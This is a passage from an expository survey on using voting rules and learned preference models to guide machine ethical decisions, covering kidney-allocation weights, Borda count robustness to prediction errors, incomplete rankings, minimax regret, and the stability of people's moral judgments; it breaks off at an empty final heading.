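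### Why the kidney scores are not quite a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues say the kidney system involves no voting. It does not model individual respondents or apply a voting rule to rankings. Freedman and colleagues nonetheless describe their scores as aggregating moral judgments, an approach close to the theory that treats votes as noisy evidence about an underlying truth.

The scores resemble a vote on the eight patient types. When everyone compares every pair, the Bradley-Terry model always orders the types by how often people chose them. The Borda count adds up the same pairwise votes, so it would produce the same order.

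The algorithm, however, chooses between whole sets of transplants, which the respondents never compared. Suppose there are two ways to carry out two transplants. One would save a patient of the top type and a patient of the bottom type, whose scores add up to 1 + 0.003 = 1.003. The other would save patients of the second and third types, whose scores add up to 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339. The algorithm would pick the first set because its total is higher.

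The result depends on treating the scores as amounts of moral value. Noothigattu and colleagues object that preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't imply that saving the young one is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues also doubted that the scores should count in this way, and tried a second set of weights that kept the order but fell in nearly equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those weights, the second set of transplants in the example would win by 1.997 to 1.993.

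Such reversals evidently had little effect overall, because the simulations matched each patient type at nearly the same rate under both sets of weights. The order of the types mattered most. The objection is therefore less important in practice, at least for ties between solutions of equal size. It would be more serious if the algorithm used the scores to decide whether one patient should take priority over two others, which Freedman and colleagues refused to allow.

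They also advised against using their weights in a real exchange. A real policy would need more than two possible ages, medical advice on matters such as the prognosis after skin cancer, and the participation of patients, donors and hospital staff.

### Later research, but no reported deployment

Researchers have since reused parts of all three systems. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, a later study by Kim and colleagues treats the weights of Moral Machine voters as draws from a common distribution. This lets researchers use other people's answers to help estimate each voter's weights, which improves the predictions and partly compensates for having only 14 answers per person.

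*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used the models of 18 of the food charity's stakeholders as realistic data for simulations. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) mentions the charity's use of the Borda count as one way for people who contribute parts of an AI system to govern it together, but does not implement this. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) continued the kidney work with survey data from the Duke University research group.

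None of these papers reports that any of the three systems has made real decisions. Lee and colleagues came closest, since they connected their tool to the charity's existing software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop.

### What simple models of kidney decisions miss

Some of the researchers behind the kidney system later examined whether such models resemble how people reason. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to explain three choices, each between two patients. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents.

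Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose such a person would save a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would live five years longer. The same person would not choose a patient with two dependents over a patient with one who would live even one year longer. A linear model gives each dependent the same weight, which would have to equal at least five years of life to fit the first choice and at most one year to fit the second. Asking the person more questions would not resolve this conflict.

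The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought a patient's children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Others considered the features in order of priority. One looked first at the years of life gained, and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that measure. Many participants said weighing the features best described their approach, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

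Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and several said that more information might change their judgments. A model that learns from a fixed set of answers misses the changes that occur when people explain their reasons or get more information.

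The study does not show how often these shortcomings would lead to a different decision. The sample was small, people's accounts of their own reasoning may be inaccurate, and the researchers deliberately chose two comparisons that earlier respondents had found difficult. The food charity's results suggest that simple models can predict many answers. Participants there also often wrote rules with thresholds, but the linear models predicted their answers slightly better on average than those rules did. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, which were less accurate than the linear models.

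A linear model can predict most of a person's answers and still fail in cases where a threshold matters. Adding more voters will not help if many of them use similar thresholds.

In a study by Keswani and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Most wanted a person to make the final decision. A food charity or a hospital could arrange this, but there is no time to consult a person when a self-driving car's brakes fail.

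## Which rule copes best with predicted or incomplete rankings?

Even an accurate learned model gets some voters' rankings wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result from predicted rankings as from the voters' true ones. They studied rules that rank all the options, as the food charity's system does.

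### The Mallows model of prediction error

They described the errors with a model that Colin Mallows published in 1957. The model starts from a true ranking, and other rankings are less likely the more pairs they order differently. A ranking with *d* pairs in the wrong order has a probability proportional to φ^*d*, where φ is between 0 and 1. Predictions are almost always right when φ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1.

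Suppose a voter's true ranking is *a > b > c* and φ is 0.5.

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a > b > c* | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| *a > c > b* | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| *b > a > c* | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| *b > c > a* | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| *c > a > b* | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| *c > b > a* | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

Adding up the rows gives a 67% probability that the prediction ranks *a* above *b* and a 76% probability that it ranks *a* above *c*. Errors are more common between neighbours in the true ranking than between options further apart.

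The model suits this purpose because designers train and test their software on pairwise comparisons, so they already know what share of pairs it orders correctly. Kahng and colleagues put this share at about 90% for the food charity. The value of φ this implies depends on how far apart the compared options were in a voter's ranking. If they were neighbours, φ is 0.11 and the software almost never misorders distant options, which the researchers considered too optimistic. If they were typically a voter's first and tenth choices, φ is about 0.71 and the software orders neighbours correctly only 58% of the time.

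### Why the Borda count keeps its order

Kahng and colleagues proved that if one option leads another by a large enough margin in the true Borda scores, the predicted scores will very probably put the two in the same order. The lead needed per voter depends on how accurate the predictions are, but not on the number of voters. The chance of a reversal falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

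With three options and φ = 0.5, a voter's true first choice receives 1.43 points on average instead of 2, her second choice still receives 1, and her last choice receives 0.57 instead of 0. The gaps between the options' average scores therefore shrink to 43% of their true size, but the options stay in the same order. Individual predictions still vary at random, but this matters less as more voters take part.

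With more options, the gaps shrink unevenly because an error can only move a first choice down and a last choice up, while errors about middle options partly cancel out. A very narrow lead can then reverse even in a large electorate, so the theorem has to require a minimum lead.

The proof also assumes that the software makes independent errors about different voters, so it does not cover errors that the voters' models share.

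### Why majority rules can change their order

The second theorem concerns rules, such as Copeland's and Kemeny's, that follow the majority order whenever the majorities produce one without ties or cycles. Kahng and colleagues proved that for any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any choice among three or more options, some profiles have clear majorities that prediction errors will almost certainly reverse if there are enough voters.

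Their construction uses two groups. Suppose 55% of voters hold *a > b > c*, the other 45% hold *b > c > a*, and φ is again 0.5. In a large electorate, the results are:

| Measure | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring *a* to *b* | 55% | 47% |
| Share preferring *a* to *c* | 55% | 57% |
| Share preferring *b* to *c* | 100% | 67% |
| Borda points per voter for *a* | 1.10 | 1.04 |
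| Borda points per voter for *b* | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| Borda points per voter for *c* | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The larger group ranks *a* directly above *b*, so the software reverses the pair for a third of those voters. The smaller group ranks *c* between *b* and *a*, so the software reverses *a* and *b* for only 24% of its voters. Option *a* therefore loses more support than it gains, and *b* becomes the Condorcet winner. Adding voters makes this outcome more certain, because the share preferring *a* approaches 47%. If the smaller group ranked seventeen more options between *b* and *a*, and the larger group ranked those options last, even a majority of nearly 75% for *a* over *b* would reverse.

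The Borda count picks *b* in both columns, so it passes the test of Kahng and colleagues, which compares a rule's choices only with each other. Yet 55% of the voters prefer *a* to *b*. For a designer who thinks *a* should win, both kinds of rule pick the wrong option once the rankings are predicted.

The theorem shows that such profiles exist, but not how common they are. Kahng and colleagues also point out that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because a lead in Borda points and a majority measure strength differently.

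### What the simulations measured

To check realistic sizes, the researchers simulated 100 voters and 40 options. They generated true rankings, added errors with φ between 0.1 and 0.9, and recorded how often the Borda count reversed a pair of options.

When the true rankings clustered around one common order, no reversals occurred for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.4, the reversal rate stayed below 1% even for the closest pairs, whose scores differed by less than one point per voter. At φ = 0.9, the rate for those pairs was nearly half. In every setting, the rate fell quickly as the true difference in scores grew.

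The Borda count reversed the closest pairs much more often when half the true rankings clustered around one order and half around its reverse. At φ = 0.4, it reversed roughly 40% of them. Many options have almost equal scores in such a divided electorate, so these pairs were mostly near-ties, and reversing them is a small error by the Borda count's own standard.

Kahng and colleagues tested only the Borda count. Their simulations show that it copes well with errors when the scores clearly differ, but they do not show that it copes better than Copeland's rule or plurality on typical profiles.

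Research on votes that change at random gives some support to the Borda count. Stability alone is a poor standard in this research, because a rule that ignores the votes and always picks the same option is perfectly stable (*Designing Stable Elections*, 2020). In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) therefore considers only fair rules that give no voter much influence and never elect an option that loses head-to-head to every other option. He conjectures that the Borda count preserves the result best among these rules, but has proved this only for three options and for changes so large that the new votes hardly resemble the old ones. An older conjecture holds that plurality is the most stable, but plurality can elect an option that loses to all the others.

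Predicting the winner directly would be simpler than predicting every voter's ranking, but a voting rule can't safely gain much from such a prediction. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) studies rules that receive accurate rankings and a forecast of which option has the highest total utility. It proves that if a rule's worst-case result improves substantially when the forecast is right, the rule can't guarantee anything when the forecast is wrong.

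### One correct ranking or one for each voter?

In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that the options have a single correct order and that each ballot is a noisy version of it, drawn from a Mallows model, and ask how many ballots a rule needs to recover that order.

The rules that follow majority orders need few ballots to find the right order. Each voter is more likely than not to order any given pair correctly, so a majority of many voters is very likely to be right about it. The number of ballots needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and no rule can improve on that rate. With φ = 0.5, a standard bound shows that about 125 ballots are enough to order ten options correctly with 95% probability, and about 210 are enough for a hundred.

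Caragiannis and colleagues could guarantee that the Borda count finds the correct order only if the number of ballots grows roughly with the square of the number of options, though Borda may need fewer. Plurality needs a number that grows exponentially. With 30 options and φ = 0.5, their formula gives more than 33 million ballots for even a 75% chance of the correct order, because the two weakest options almost never come first on a ballot, so plurality cannot tell them apart. This matters less for a machine that needs only a winner. They note that earlier work found plurality close to optimal for that task.

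The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about voters' true rankings. Caragiannis and colleagues treat all disagreement as error, while Kahng and colleagues let voters' true rankings differ and treat only the software's mistakes as error. If everyone's true ranking is *a > b > c*, errors at φ = 0.5 reduce the majority for *a* over *b* from 100% to 67%, but they cannot overturn it. The reversal in the two-group example requires voters who really disagree, so that errors can affect one side more than the other.

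For ethical disagreement, the second assumption is safer. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah themselves call the idea of objective noise arguable in political elections, where opinions are subjective, but a perfect fit for crowdsourced estimates. Ethics may be more like estimation if there is a moral truth, but the Mallows model with one correct ranking also requires people's opinions to scatter at random around that truth. The disagreement between stakeholders who put need first and those who put short drives first is not random.

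One weakness of assuming that each voter has a single true ranking is that some of the food charity's participants ranked recipients differently when they wrote rules than when they judged cases. The assumption leaves open whether there is a moral truth and requires only that the machine represent people accurately. Under this assumption, the case for the Borda count is stronger when learned models supply the ballots, at least until somebody tests the rules side by side.

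*Modal Ranking* also identifies a rule that recovers a single correct order under almost any kind of noise, as long as rankings closer to the truth are more common. The rule returns the most frequent ranking. But even ten options have so many possible rankings that in most electorates each would appear at most once, and the rule would give no guidance.

### Possible and necessary winners

A designer can also leave missing preferences blank and work out what follows from the known ones. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) distinguishes voters who have not answered at all from voters who have compared only some of the options. In both cases, the question is whether the missing answers could still change the result.

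Konczak and Lang introduced the two standard concepts for incomplete rankings in 2005, according to *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025). A possible winner wins under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a necessary winner wins under all of them.

Suppose a charity uses the Borda count with five stakeholders. Two hold *a > b > c*, one holds *b > c > a*, and the other two have said only that they prefer *b* to *c*. The three complete ballots give *a* and *b* 4 points each and *c* 1 point. If those two stakeholders both rank *a* first, *a* wins by 8 to 6. If they both rank it last, *b* wins by 8 to 4. So *a* and *b* are possible winners, *c* cannot win, and there is no necessary winner.

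Software can check for a necessary winner quickly under positional scoring rules. To test whether *a* must win, it completes the ballots for each rival in the way that helps that rival most against *a*. Each ballot adds separately to the score gap between the two, so the software can complete the ballots one at a time. Checking whether *a* is a possible winner is harder, because a single completion must put *a* ahead of every rival, and a change that hurts one rival may help another. This problem is NP-complete for many rules, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For Copeland's rule, even checking for a necessary winner is hard.

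Identifying an option that must lose can also be useful. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) shows which pairwise results are enough to guarantee that an option loses, and derives lower bounds on how many comparisons this takes. The designer should still keep such an option on the Borda ballots, because removing *c* from the example would erase the only information the last two stakeholders gave.

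### Choosing the smallest worst-case regret

Possible and necessary winners do not tell the charity where to send the food today. In 2011, Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, proposed a way to choose. An option's regret is the number of points by which it falls short of the winner. For each option, the designer finds the completion of the rankings that makes this shortfall largest, and then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. They call this criterion minimax regret. (It can be used with many scoring methods and is separate from the minimax voting rule.)

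| Option chosen | Worst case for the two incomplete ballots | Winner's points | Chosen option's points | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | both *b > c > a* | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| *b* | both *a > b > c* | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| *c* | both *a > b > c* | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The charity should therefore choose *b*. For positional rules, calculation time grows with the number of voters times the cube of the number of options, which is manageable for a few dozen stakeholders and a hundred recipients. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) also gives fast methods for the minimax voting rule and Bucklin's rule, and shows that the problem is hard for Copeland's rule.

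The same calculation also determines the next question. Since *a* is the option that could still beat *b*, the software asks one of the last two stakeholders to compare them. If she prefers *b*, it is certain to at least tie for first place, and the software can stop asking questions. If she prefers *a*, the largest regret for *a* falls to 1 and the software recommends *a* instead.

Lu and Boutilier tested this method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It found a guaranteed Borda winner after an average of 11.8 pairwise questions per person, compared with 20.6 for random questions and 25 for a complete ranking. On 3,662 ballots from an Irish election with twelve candidates, it needed 18.6 questions per voter to guarantee a winner, but 5.8 were enough to reduce the largest regret to 18% of its initial value. A charity could use such questions to settle a standing policy.

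Whoever picks the questions can influence the outcome. In the example, suppose one of the last two stakeholders truly ranks the options *a > b > c* and the other *b > a > c*. Asking only the first makes *a* win, while asking only the second makes *b* win. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) proves that, for the common scoring-based rules it studies, a computer can quickly find a selection of questions that makes a chosen option win whenever such a selection exists.

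Minimax regret can also select an option that could never win. In an example from Lu and Boutilier, each voter gives one point to each of her top two options. Ten voters support *a* and *b*, ten support *b* and *c*, and 21 have incomplete rankings that exclude *b* from the top two but include *a* or *c*. Option *b* therefore gets exactly 20 points, and either *a* or *c* must get at least 21. Minimax regret still selects *b* because it can fall short of the winner by at most 11 points, while *a* and *c* could each fall short by 21. A cautious designer may accept *b* as a compromise, but she could not justify it to the voters as a possible winner.

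The criterion is also pessimistic because it gives an unlikely completion as much influence as a likely one. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) contrasts it with treating both orders of an unknown pair as equally likely and with predicting the missing answers from other voters' rankings. If a reliable model predicted that both undecided stakeholders would rank *a* first, choosing *b* to guard against the opposite would be a mistake. A designer could combine the methods by accepting the model's confident predictions and treating the remaining comparisons as missing.

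Some recent evidence on incomplete data also favours the Borda count, though for a different goal. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested how well voting rules choose among written statements using only a sample of preferences. It measured how close each choice came to a statement that no group of voters could veto, where a group's veto power is proportional to its size. Of the standard rules, the Borda count did best and plurality did worst. But the rules finished in the same order on other data where they had complete information, so the results probably reflect which options each rule favours rather than how well it handles missing preferences.

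### Deliberately false ballots

The Borda count's resistance to random error gives little protection against ballots that someone falsifies on purpose, for instance by opening many accounts on a survey website. With 40 options, replacing one ballot can change the gap between two options by up to 78 points, so ten false ballots among 100 can erase a lead of 7.8 points per voter. In a pairwise comparison, those ten ballots can shift at most ten votes from one side to the other, however many options there are.

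Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, looked for a rule that withstands an attacker who sees all the ballots and may replace just under a tenth of them with anything. They assumed that honest ballots follow a Mallows model around one central ranking. They warn that a single unusual ballot can badly distort the most likely central ranking, which is the one Kemeny's rule returns.

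If the honest voters mostly agree, simple majorities are enough. At φ = 0.5, about 67% of honest ballots order two neighbouring options correctly, so at least about 57% of all ballots still do after an attacker replaces a tenth of them. When φ is close to 1, honest majorities are so thin that a few false ballots can reverse them. For this case, Liu and Moitra designed an algorithm that estimates each option's position in the central ranking and repeatedly refines its estimate of how much honest ballots should vary. The bound on its total error depends on the share of false ballots and on φ, but not on the number of options.

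The number of ballots the guarantee requires grows with the square of the ratio of the number of options to the share of false ballots. For 40 options and 5% false ballots, that is 640,000 ballots before accounting for some further factors. A survey on the scale of Moral Machine might provide this many, but a food charity's panel could not.

Assuming a single central ranking is also more troubling here than it was for random errors, because the algorithm cannot determine why a ballot is unusual. If 8% of voters sincerely hold a moral view far from everyone else's, their ballots can look the same as those from an organised attack, and a rule built to limit an attacker's influence would limit theirs too.

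## How much must rankings change before the choice changes?

A ballot that is accurate when someone fills it in can be out of date a month later. Whether this affects the machine's choice depends on how much the recorded rankings would have to change to produce a different winner, and on how much people actually change their minds. The options stay the same here, so this question is separate from option-set stability.

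### Counting swaps, voters and chances

The smallest change a voter can make to a ranking is to swap two neighbouring options. Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind (2013), in *On Elections with Robust Winners*, treat such swaps as voters' errors and ask whether a given number of them can change the outcome. An election's robustness radius is the largest number of swaps that cannot change the outcome, wherever they occur. Shiryaev and colleagues found fast algorithms for this problem for every positional scoring rule and for the rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

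The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the outcome by altering their ballots in any way. A voter who reverses her ranking of ten options counts as one change by this measure, although she has made 45 swaps of adjacent options. In 2012, Lirong Xia studied how to compute the margin of victory for various voting rules.

Both measures describe the worst case, in which the changes happen where they most affect the result. A margin of one voter can mean that only one particular person could change the result, or that any of fifty could. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, therefore estimate how often random changes alter the winner. They replace every ballot with a random variation of itself, using the Mallows model that Kahng and colleagues used for prediction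 errors. They do this 500 times at each noise level and count how often the original winner still wins.

The noise level runs from 0, where nothing changes, to 1, where every ballot is completely random. At 0.2, a tenth of the pairs on an average ballot change order, which is 4.5 of the 45 pairs when there are ten options. Boehmer and colleagues summarise an election by its threshold, the noise level at which the original winner's chance of winning falls below 50%.

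### The eleven voters again

In the eleven-voter profile, four voters rank *a > b > c*, two rank *b > a > c*, three rank *b > c > a* and two rank *c > a > b*. Each voter can swap her top two options or her bottom two, so 22 single swaps are possible.

| Rule | Winner | Single swaps that give another option the win | Single swaps that leave a tie or no winner | Fewest swaps that give another option the win |
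|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | *a* | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Plurality | *b* | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Borda | *b* | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If one of the four *a > b > c* voters moves *b* to the top, *b* beats *a* by 6 to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner. If one of the *b > a > c* voters moves *a* to the top, *a* wins under plurality by 5 to 4. Under the Borda count, the same swap only ties *a* and *b* at 13 points each, and a second *b > a > c* voter must make it for *a* to win by 14 to 12.

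The margin of victory is one voter under all three rules, so it does not show this difference. A single *b > c > a* voter who reversed her whole ranking would also give *a* the Borda win by 14 to 12.

It is easy to find a profile in which the Borda count is more fragile than plurality or pairwise majority, so one example does not establish a general result. Suppose seven voters hold *a > b > c* and three hold *b > c > a*. Option *a* wins under all three rules, but its Borda lead is only 14 to 13. If one of the seven swaps *a* and *b*, *b* wins the Borda count. Three of the seven must make that swap before *b* wins under plurality or pairwise majority.

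### How the rules compare under random changes

To compare rules more generally, Boehmer and colleagues generated elections with 100 voters and ten options. When voters' rankings varied around a single common ranking, Copeland's rule and the Borda count had the most robust winners, followed by Bucklin's rule, instant-runoff voting and plurality. The gap was widest when the original ballots were completely random, with a threshold of about 0.2 for plurality and instant-runoff voting and about 0.4 for Copeland, Borda and Bucklin.

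The researchers attribute the weakness of plurality to hidden contenders. Suppose 50 of 99 voters rank *a* first and *b* second, and the other 49 rank *b* first and *a* last. Plurality picks *a*, but *b* would win if any one of the 50 swapped her top two options. Option *a* can't easily make up for the lost vote, because the other 49 voters rank it last. The Borda count already picks *b*, by a wide margin if there are many options, so part of its robustness comes from choosing a different winner.

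Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020) simulated 800 elections in *On the Robustness of Winners* and found that Borda winners usually withstood random swaps in voters' rankings better than plurality winners. They add that a plurality winner has more first places to lose than any other option, while under the Borda count most options are about as likely to gain a point from a random swap as to lose one. In one of their plurality elections, the option in seventh place became the most likely winner after about a tenth of all possible swaps, because many voters had ranked it near the top.

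The food charity's dispatchers would see a shortlist of recipients instead of a single winner. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) studies rules that choose a fixed number of options. It reports that changing the outcome took the most random swaps in the rankings when the rule picked the options with the highest Borda scores.

The 2022 simulations compared the rules under the same kind of noise that Kahng and colleagues studied. The Borda count did better than plurality but no better than Copeland's rule, so the profiles in which such noise reliably reverses clear majorities were evidently not typical.

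Robustness is also not always desirable. Suppose 51 voters rank ten options from 1 to 10 and 49 rank them from 10 to 1. All five rules choose option 1. Under instant-runoff voting, option 1's only serious rival is option 10, which is nine places away on every ballot, so small changes rarely reverse the result. Under Copeland's rule, the rival is option 2, which is next to option 1 on every ballot, and swaps by two voters are enough to reverse that majority. Boehmer and colleagues consider fragility more reasonable here, because the election depends on a tiny difference in size between two opposed camps.

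### Results from real elections

Boehmer and colleagues also examined real contests, but each only under the rule it had used, so these results can't show how the rules compare.

| Contests | Who counts as a voter | Rule | Typical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 Formula 1 seasons, 1981–2018 | each race | points for the top places | 0.36 on average |
| 1,317 Polish city councils, 2014 | each constituency | plurality | 0.78 on average, without ties |
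| 12 UK general elections, 1974–2019 | each constituency | plurality | above 0.9 in ten of the twelve |

In the 2007 Formula 1 season, the champion won by one point. Of the 357 possible single swaps, 20 would have made him lose the title. With an average of five random swaps across the season, he had a 22% chance of losing it. In the British election of February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an average of about 13 random swaps across 635 constituencies, Labour had a 12% chance of losing first place.

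Most of the plurality winners were much safer than this, although plurality was the most fragile rule in the simulations. In the British elections, the largest party led by 118 seats on average. The choice of rule can evidently matter less than how one-sided the votes are.

The gap between the winner and the runner-up is only a rough guide to robustness. Its correlation with the threshold was 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish councils. The 2008 Formula 1 champion won by one point but remained the most likely winner even after many random swaps, while the 1988 champion won by three points and a little noise made another driver the more likely winner. A designer who wants to know how safe a machine's choice is should therefore simulate random swaps on the whole profile. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that the same simulation could be used to break ties, in favor of the option that is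 more robust to random swaps.

### Why some jump is unavoidable

Any voting rule that always returns a single winner, and doesn't choose the same option for every profile, has profiles where swapping two neighbouring options in one voter's ranking changes the winner. Such a rule must give different winners for at least two profiles, and a series of these swaps can turn one profile into the other. The winner must change at some step in the series. With more voters, each swap changes a smaller share of the profile, but one swap can still change the winner.

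If the machine chooses by lottery, each option's probability can change gradually as rankings change. In the eleven-voter profile, there are 33 Borda points in total and one swap moves one point from one option to another, so a lottery based on Borda points would change each option's chance by at most about three percentage points. The machine must still carry out a single option.

One might hope to avoid jumps by letting the machine choose from a continuous range of policies. Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that this is not always enough. In a simple version of her theorem, a food charity's policy has two adjustable quantities, the weight on need and the weight on short drives. Each voter's preference is the direction in which she wants to move the policy, like a compass bearing, and the rule combines these into one collective direction. Chichilnisky showed that no such rule can have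 all of the following properties:

- It treats voters equally.
- It returns the common direction when everyone agrees.
- It is continuous, so that small enough changes in the voters' directions never cause a large change in the result.

The proof for two voters counts the full turns made by the collective direction. If the first voter's direction makes one full turn while the second's stays fixed, a continuous rule returns the result to where it started after some whole number of turns, *d*. Since the rule treats voters equally, the result also makes *d* turns if the second voter turns and the first stays fixed. If both turn together, the result makes *d + d* = 2*d* turns. But the two voters then agree all the way round, so the result must match them and turn exactly once, which is impossible because no whole number *d* satisfies 2*d* = 1.

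The average of two voters' directions jumps when those directions are exactly opposite. Suppose one voter wants to go due north and the other due south. If the second voter leans very slightly east, the average points almost due east, and if she leans very slightly west, it points almost due west.

Chichilnisky's theorem thus shows that a jump can come from the shape of the set of possible preferences, not only from having a short list of options. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal later proved that, under some technical conditions, a continuous rule of this kind exists exactly when that set can shrink continuously to a point, which a line can do but a circle can't. For example, on a line, if voters disagree only about how many extra miles a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer area, the median answer never moves further than the largest change in any one voter's answer.

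Lists of feature weights can also be combined without sudden jumps, as long as a list may be all zeros to express complete indifference. The average weights in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues therefore change smoothly as voters change, but the jump returns when the car uses those weights to choose between braking and swerving.

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons between two patients, and six of these appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed the people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in a first study and 52 in a second.

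When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, individuals answered repeated questions the same way at least 99% of the time. On controversial comparisons, they departed from their own usual answer in around 10 to 18% of cases, according to the paper's summary, though the averages for individual comparisons run from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated question.

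These figures understate how often two sessions disagree. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently in each session, will give different answers in two sessions about 24% of the time.

In the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so rushing does not seem to explain the changes. Their answers were also less stable when a model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of the changes occurred because the decision felt close. A designer most needs answers to these close questions, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

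Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. But even models of an imaginary respondent who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89%, so a good part of the apparent change came from fitting each model to so few answers.

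A larger study by the same research group had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

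People varied widely around the average. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, which put 147 people in a group with both stable answers and stable models and 153 in a group with neither. Over time, the stable group came to rely on fewer features, while the unstable group kept using many and weighted them differently from session to session. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, and in three of four tests that group's error rate increased with time since training.

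### Noise, uncertainty or second thoughts

A person whose answers change may still have a coherent view. A conference abstract, *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, reports a test of whether moral preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. The choices of all 28 participants fitted two models, one in which a person has a single transitive ranking but answers noisily, and one in which a person is uncertain between several transitive rankings. The statistical comparison favoured the second model. A sample of 28 is too small to show how common exceptions are.

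The two models suggest different ways to count a vote. If a person has one ranking and sometimes answers carelessly, the designer should give her whole vote to her most common answer. If she is truly uncertain, the designer could split her vote in proportion to her answers.

The two methods can produce different winners. Suppose 55 people choose *a* 85% of the time and 45 people choose *b* 99% of the time. Counting each person's usual answer gives *a* a majority of 55 to 45. Splitting each person's vote by how often they choose each option gives *a* only 55 × 0.85 + 45 × 0.01 = 47.2 votes, so *b* wins. *b* would usually win a single survey too, because *a* would get 47.2 answers on average. With more voters in the same proportions, *b* would be even more likely to win the survey.

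People also change their answers to correct them. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and then judged them again. In the first round, 62% of the paired judgments were inconsistent. Participants fully resolved 46% of those inconsistencies in the second round and made 7% worse.

Average inconsistency fell by 23% when people saw the cases separately again and by 38% when they saw each pair on one screen. Asking people to check their own consistency first increased the reduction to 48%, but the extra improvement was not statistically significant. Random noise would not lower the whole group's average inconsistency, so people seem to have reconsidered some of their answers. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, since people can make the same mistake in two equivalent cases.

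A second answer can therefore be better evidence than the first, especially if the survey shows similar cases together. A designer who averages the two answers would lose some of that improvement.

### When individual changes reverse a majority

Suppose 55 of 100 voters have a settled preference for *a* and 45 for *b*, but each gives the opposite answer with probability 15%, independently of the others. On average, 55 × 0.85 + 45 × 0.15 = 53.5 answers favour *a*, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 3.6. In a survey of these voters, *b* comes out ahead about 13% of the time and ties with *a* about 7% of the time. If a coin decides the ties, *b* wins about one survey in six.

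The table gives the chance of a reversal for other majorities and numbers of voters, with the same 15% rate.

| Settled majority | 100 voters | 1,000 voters | 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | 42% | 27% | 2.5% |
| 55% to 45% | 17% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 60% to 40% | 3% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With 1,000 voters, a majority of 55% reverses only about once in a thousand surveys. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows with the square root of that number.

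A small panel can't rely on this. In one comparison by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient, and people gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that it is hard to be certain of the group's choice. If all 52 participants were equally stable and changed independently, the group would favour the second patient in roughly one session in four.

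### When people change together

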